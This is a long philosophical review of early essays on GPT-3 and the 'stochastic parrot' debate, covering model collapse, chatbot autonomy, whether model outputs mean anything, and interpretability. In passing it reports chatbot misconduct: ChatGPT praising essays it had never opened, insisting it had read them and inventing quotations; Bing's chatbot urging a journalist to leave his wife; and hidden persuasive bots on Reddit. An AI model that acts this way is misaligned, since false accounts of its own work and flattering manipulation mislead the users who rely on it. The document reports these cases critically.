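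There is much less evidence that it has happened. Farrell reports that the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have not seen the AI-driven democratic disasters that many people predicted. But Rini was describing a slow drift in people's impressions, which could happen without any disaster and would be difficult to measure. Farrell also describes a hypothesis from two other scholars that fits Rini's forecast better. They suggest that a model's mistakes tend to be typical things to say, so they may sound more plausible than the truth and fool readers who are good at spotting liars.

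The last forecast, that models would train on their own output, has come true in two ways. One is the accidental way she described, in which bots' text ends up on the web and then in the next model's training data. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles. The share classed as AI-written rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared and leveled off at around half. Detectors make mistakes, and Graphite also found that search engines mostly showed people the human-written articles, so AI-written articles make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is published.

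Rini called the result "endlessly recursive semantic cannibalism", and for a while it seemed that training on model-generated text might make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from its predecessor, and repeated this for several generations. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits in various colors.

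The collapse depends on throwing the old data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), studied what happens when each generation's text joins the earlier data instead of replacing it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, $n$. When the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the error grows in proportion to

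$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64,$$

so it never gets much worse than it was after the first generation. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. The web works more like the second case, since people's old writing does not vanish when bots add to it.

Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained largely on such text that did better on science and mathematics questions than the larger model that had generated much of it. None of this refutes Rini, because she never said that the models would get worse. She worried about whether stating opinions in public would come to seem pointless if they were all just material for the next model. She wrote that she had no idea, which is still a reasonable answer.

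### From zeitgeist to future persons

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and many people laughed at him. Rini responded the next month with a Guardian essay, *Should we worry about sentient AI?* She thought Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA but that the mockery was misplaced, because people will one day create artificial beings that are sentient. The Prindle Institute credits her with also arguing that people may have strong biases against recognizing such a being.

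Daily Nous held a second symposium on language models in March 2023, and Rini's contribution, *Don't Miss the Magic*, was much more cheerful. She compared the models to electricity in the late nineteenth century, which seemed miraculous for about a decade and then became ordinary. She repeated that the models have no minds, but urged philosophers to enjoy the wonder as well as sound the alarm, because the dangers would outlast the wonder. Her 2020 essay had told a darker version of the same story and ended in melancholy.

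Eric Schwitzgebel, another contributor, argued in *Don't Create AI Systems of Disputable Moral Status (Redux)* (2023) that engineers should avoid building systems whose claim to moral concern reasonable people could dispute. People could do terrible harm to such a system by wrongly denying it moral standing, or sacrifice human interests for nothing by wrongly granting it. He also wanted user interfaces to make clear that today's systems are not conscious.

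Rini soon gave advice that is in tension with the 2020 essay. In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, a draft from August 2023, Rini still calls current chatbots mindless and assumes that self-aware AI is at least 50 to 100 years away, but argues that people should sometimes treat chatbots as if they were autonomous, for the people's own sake. Rini uses "autonomy" in Kant's sense of governing one's own choices by reasons.

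Rini begins her argument with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss children play marbles. Children who helped make the rules followed them better than those who got them from someone else. Piaget concluded that autonomy grows from give-and-take between equals. Rini also infers from his work that giving orders is bad for the person who gives them, because someone who never has to justify a demand loses practice in telling reasons from whims. Parents of small children run this risk, but their children grow up and argue back. Chatbots can seem to reason, and companies design them to please, so a user may spend decades giving orders to something that feels like a person and never objects. Rini's remedy is to ask chatbots for their opinions, invite them to disagree, and take their arguments seriously.

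To show that this is less absurd than it sounds, Rini imagines a program that accurately predicts what every social media user will post about an election. People would be horrified at being so predictable, but they would go on treating themselves as autonomous, and she thinks human autonomy consists partly in treating ourselves that way. It is then a small step to treat a chatbot as autonomous too. This is her answer to the question she raised in 2020 about what it means to be indistinguishable from a language model.

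A small version of the program already existed. Schwitzgebel and two colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett for *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). Experts on Dennett picked his real answer from a set of five about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Rini's premise about servile chatbots has some support. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) describes the models of the time as too servile, passive and incurious to help much with critical thinking, and the philosophers interviewed for it preferred talking to other philosophers. In a January 2026 speech published by the University of Oxford, the speaker raised a similar worry about people consulting flattering chatbots on every part of their lives, and proposed philosophical inquiry as a model for AI that preserves autonomy.

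The step from marbles to chatbots is weaker. Piaget studied children interacting with other people, and Rini has no evidence that giving orders to software harms adults. Her remedy also conflicts with her own diagnosis. She argues that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was still being obedient when it declared its love for a journalist and urged him to leave his wife, because he had pressed it to play a darker self. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that disagrees because the user invited it to is also obeying. Real give-and-take would need a system that objects without being asked, which depends more on developers than on users.

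Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, object on moral grounds that people who behave toward chatbots as they would toward moral agents can fail to respect themselves, because a chatbot cannot respect them in return. Rini could reply that users who follow her advice don't make this mistake, because they know they are pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, makes that reply more plausible by treating conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. But make-believe is hard to keep up for decades, and Lemoine stopped treating his own conversations that way within months.

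Rini also considers manipulation. Companies control what chatbots say, so users who take a chatbot's arguments seriously may make themselves easy targets. She answers that people deal with car salespeople all the time, and that a manipulator's bad motives will come out if people keep demanding reasons. The Reddit experiment casts some doubt on this answer, because its users were practiced at demanding reasons and still told the hidden bots more than a hundred times that a comment had changed their minds.

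## The two essays and the "stochastic parrots" argument

Rini's "all-electronic statistical parrot" came before "stochastic parrot", the most famous phrase in the criticism of language models, although it now sounds like an allusion to that phrase. The linguist Emily Bender coined "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) in September or October 2020, while writing a paper that appeared in March 2021.

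### Who called it a parrot first

Rini's parrot is one of several bird jokes about Twitter, along with the "tweets and chirps of our internet flock", and she builds no argument on it. Justin Khoo, another contributor to the symposium that Zimmermann edited, did use the comparison in an argument. He argued that governments may regulate bots because free speech protects the communication of thoughts, and bots "speak" only as parrots do. Bots string symbols together into words without aiming to share a thought or knowing what the symbols express. Khoo's reasoning already contains much of Bender's later argument, although Rini's wording is closer to Bender's.

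In May 2026 Bender said that she had not read Rini when she coined the phrase, and she called Rini's passage a "quasi-antecedent". She said the more direct inspiration was an email from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about "randomized parrots". Rini has not claimed otherwise. A footnote in her 2023 draft on chatbots and autonomy mentions her own earlier phrase and describes the 2021 paper as a later and very influential development of a similar idea. Parrots were also an obvious choice, since Descartes had used them in 1637 as an example of animals that utter words without thinking.

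Bender's reasoning predates both essays. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They presented the paper at a conference on July 7, 2020, and a reader soon recommended it in the comments under the Daily Nous essays.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. If $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of communicative intents, then meaning is a relation

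$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

which pairs each expression $e$ with the intents $i$ that people can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. A listener does this partly through the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, and partly by guessing what the speaker has in mind. A language model's training text contains only the $e$ half of these pairs. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text could teach a model the relation.

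In their famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, but it has never seen the things A and B talk about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say to messages with similar wording. A may accept this reply, but only because A supplies all of its meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus can't give any. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

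The story is meant to show that the octopus has not learned meaning and that a hard enough test would expose this. The prediction about tests has held up poorly. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears or catapults, largely because people have written so much about both, whereas the octopus learned from only two people's chat. Bender and Koller thought more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies. But a model that generalizes doesn't need to memorize every reply, and GPT-3 was already generalizing when it picked up the rule of Askell's invented language.

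Bender and Koller could fairly answer that the chatbots of 2026 have learned from more than linguistic form. They allowed that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from records of successful and unsuccessful conversations. They also said that training on computer code would give a model "partial grounding" if the code included unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, and the developers equipped the model to recognize them. Rewarding a model for writing code that passes tests comes very close to this. By their own standard, then, their argument no longer applies to most leading models, just as the narrow version of Vallor's forecast applies only to a larger GPT-3.

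They also conceded, more awkwardly for them, that a model that learned from text alone to translate as accurately as other systems would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested that accurate translation might then not require understanding. That reply preserves their claim about meaning by weakening its connection to performance. Vallor did much the same when she stopped predicting that GPT-3's successors would fail.

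Bender and Koller's discussion of how children learn language is closer to Vallor's view than their octopus example is. Like Montemayor in the symposium, they stress joint attention. They review research showing that toddlers pick up a new word from an adult who is attending to the same thing as they are, but not from a voice behind a screen. This finding would fit easily into Vallor's account of understanding as shared work.

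### The 2021 paper

The octopus story leaves open why A finds meaning in messages that have none behind them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) addresses this in a section called "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder". People communicate by keeping track of what they have in common and what the other person is thinking. They do this even with a stranger's writing, by imagining roughly who the author is and what the author assumes. Readers can't easily stop doing this, so they also imagine an author behind a model's text, which makes the text seem coherent.

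Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it and does not draw on "any model of the world" or any idea of what the reader is thinking. They say it couldn't, because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with anyone. They therefore call a language model a stochastic parrot, which they define as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning.

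The reason they give supports the claim about intent much better than the claim about the world. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, but that alone doesn't determine what structure will form inside a network that predicts text well. If a rough model of the world helps with prediction, training may produce one.

A footnote proposes a test for telling real communicative intent from text that a larger system has merely steered toward a topic. The test is whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Here the paper comes closest to Vallor, who wanted an author to hold a position when particular people questioned it. But the test seems to have an odd result, because a company could give its model communicative intent by accepting responsibility for the output, without changing the model.

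The table compares the three positions, treating Bender's two papers as one.

| | Vallor | Rini | Bender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model lack? | Understanding | A mind | Meaning and communicative intent |
| Why? | It has no history and no part in people's shared work | It is a statistical summary of what people have written | It learned only from linguistic form |
| Would more scale help? | No | It would make the text more convincing; Rini does not say it would produce a mind | No |
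| Would images, memory or social participation help? | Participation would, and it requires a history; Vallor does not discuss images | Her 2020 essay does not discuss this | Images paired with text could supply some meaning, and so could interaction; neither paper proposes memory as a remedy |

The last row matters most in 2026, because developers have since added images and memory to the models. Training on images weakens Bender's argument but hardly affects Vallor's, since a model could learn what every object looks like and still have no part in anyone's life. Memory weakens Vallor's claim that the model has no history, but it doesn't answer Bender's argument, because the octopus could not learn what a coconut is from a record of past conversations. Rewarding models for correct answers affects Rini's description more than either addition does.

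### Concerns the essays did not share

Most of the 2021 paper is about subjects other than meaning. It begins with environmental impact and cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for their own language, Dhivehi. Neither Vallor nor Rini raises the subject, except perhaps in Vallor's passing description of GPT-3's parameters as "TPU-thirsty" (TPUs are a kind of AI chip).

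The essays also do not discuss what the paper calls documentation debt, which builds up when developers collect so much text that nobody can go back and record what is in it. Without those records, it is hard to trace a harmful output to its source or hold anyone responsible. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as the budget allows someone to document, which would have ruled out GPT-3.

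Bender and colleagues share Rini's interest in whose writing a model summarizes, but they are much more suspicious of the word "us". In surveys they cite, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, while women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Both sites had helped set the standard for the filter on GPT-3's training data. Bender and colleagues warn against treating web text as representative of all humanity, and Rini comes close to doing so when she writes of a zeitgeist.

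Rini, however, predicted before the 2021 paper did that models would learn from other models' output. Bender and colleagues feared that stereotypes would grow stronger with each generation, while Rini feared that stating opinions in public would come to seem pointless. The paper could also cite an example of the kind of bot Rini expected, a GPT-3 bot that someone had released on Reddit in October 2020.

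### Vallor and "bullshit"

Vallor used an early version of a phrase that later became popular when she wrote that GPT-3 "spins some pretty good bullshit", like the job candidate with the borrowed phrases. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater published a widely read paper called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech that is indifferent to truth. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is merely indifferent, from hard bullshit, which is also meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that "bullshit" describes its errors better than "hallucination" does.

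The resemblance to Vallor is mostly in the word "bullshit". Her candidate doesn't know the business, while Frankfurt's bullshitter may understand a subject well and not care whether a statement about it is true. Someone can also care about the truth and understand little. The difference matters for later models, because training a model to give accurate answers might make it less indifferent to truth in some functional sense, but Vallor would still deny that it understood anything.

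### Do the words mean anything?

Since 2025 philosophers have argued a good deal about whether a model's sentences mean anything, whatever the model itself understands. Suppose a user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that three plausible claims about such an answer cannot all be true:

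1. The answer is meaningful.
2. An answer is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give up the first claim. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat. They think most people would say that Sita's statement was false, so her intention must have fixed which kind of bat it was about. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to pick one out. The intentions they require can be implicit ones that a speaker could never put into words. Unlike the octopus argument, theirs does not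 depend on whether a model has had any contact with bats.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's output has only "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They compare the output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell an English sentence. The pretense is often worthwhile, because readers can learn true things that way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or sports. This is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, because it is true only of the first step. After that, as Stone and Stojnić explain, the attention mechanism adjusts the numbers according to the surrounding words, and studies from 2019 and 2021 found that models separate fine-grained senses of a word in this way. They can still argue more generally that vectors, like letters,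 have no meaning in themselves. But firing patterns in a brain have no meaning in themselves either, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to identify something that connects a brain to the world and that a model could not also have.

Stone and Stojnić give up the second claim for people as well as for machines. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say that rats do. The sentence is false, not meaningless, even though the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". In another example, a doctor means to text a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can reasonably claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. According to Stone and Stojnić, something is a particular word because of the process that selected it and a causal history leading back to the word's first use. Unlike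 the ant's trail, a chatbot's words have such a history, because the chatbot learned them from people's writing.

They also argue that critics of chatbots need this conclusion. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had never opened, insisted it had read every word, and quoted lines she had not written. A critic who calls those replies false has to grant that they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that only the ersatz meaning was false, but that is a roundabout way to describe what went wrong.

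The slips of the tongue are less convincing. A person who says "rats" for "cats" still intends to speak English and to tell someone something. The example shows that a word can have its usual meaning when the speaker didn't intend to use that particular word, but the dispute is about whether words can have meaning when no one intends anything.

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defense of AI cognition, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the third claim. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. Their key premise is that philosophers should start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it, and should not let a description of the machinery overrule them. They accuse skeptics of moving from "it predicts text" to "it *just* predicts text", which is like saying that a hundred-dollar bill is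 just dyed linen and cotton. They also object to treating mistakes as evidence that there is no mind, since children make strange mistakes all the time. This objection applies to Vallor's use of GPT-3's blunders.

The book's starting point, that ChatGPT literally understands questions, is hard to accept because it is the claim the skeptics dispute. Stone and Stojnić add that the book never explains what a communicative intention would be in a system that works as ChatGPT does.

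Their own position is the most plausible of the three, and it fits both 2020 essays. Vallor denied that GPT-3 understood anything, which is compatible with its sentences having their ordinary English meanings. Rini's remark that it is "only us speaking" resembles the idea that a model's words get their meaning from a history of human use. Even Bender and Koller wrote of the conventional meaning that English associates with the octopus's messages, though they denied that the octopus had access to it.

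### Is there a model of the world?

The 2021 paper's denial of "any model of the world" is easier to investigate than its claims about meaning, because researchers can look inside a language model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that internal activity corresponding to Texas, which the prompt never mentions, helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes were often active before it began the second line.

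This is hard to describe as haphazard stitching. The method has limits, since the researchers studied a simplified copy of the model's computations and found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result also doesn't show that the model connects "Texas" to the actual place. A stored set of relations between cities and states is a model of the world in the sense that a railway timetable is. That is enough to count against the word "any", but it isn't evidence of communicative intent. Cappelen and Dever would not welcome the finding as support, because they deny that this kind of research can discover a model's mental states.

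Bender has replied to such challenges that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis that results could refute. This is fair regarding communicative intent, since no benchmark score would show that a model intended to communicate. But the description also includes claims about how models work, and those can be inaccurate. "Haphazardly" was already doubtful for GPT-3, and "linguistic forms" is too narrow for a model that has also learned from images and from the results of running its own code.
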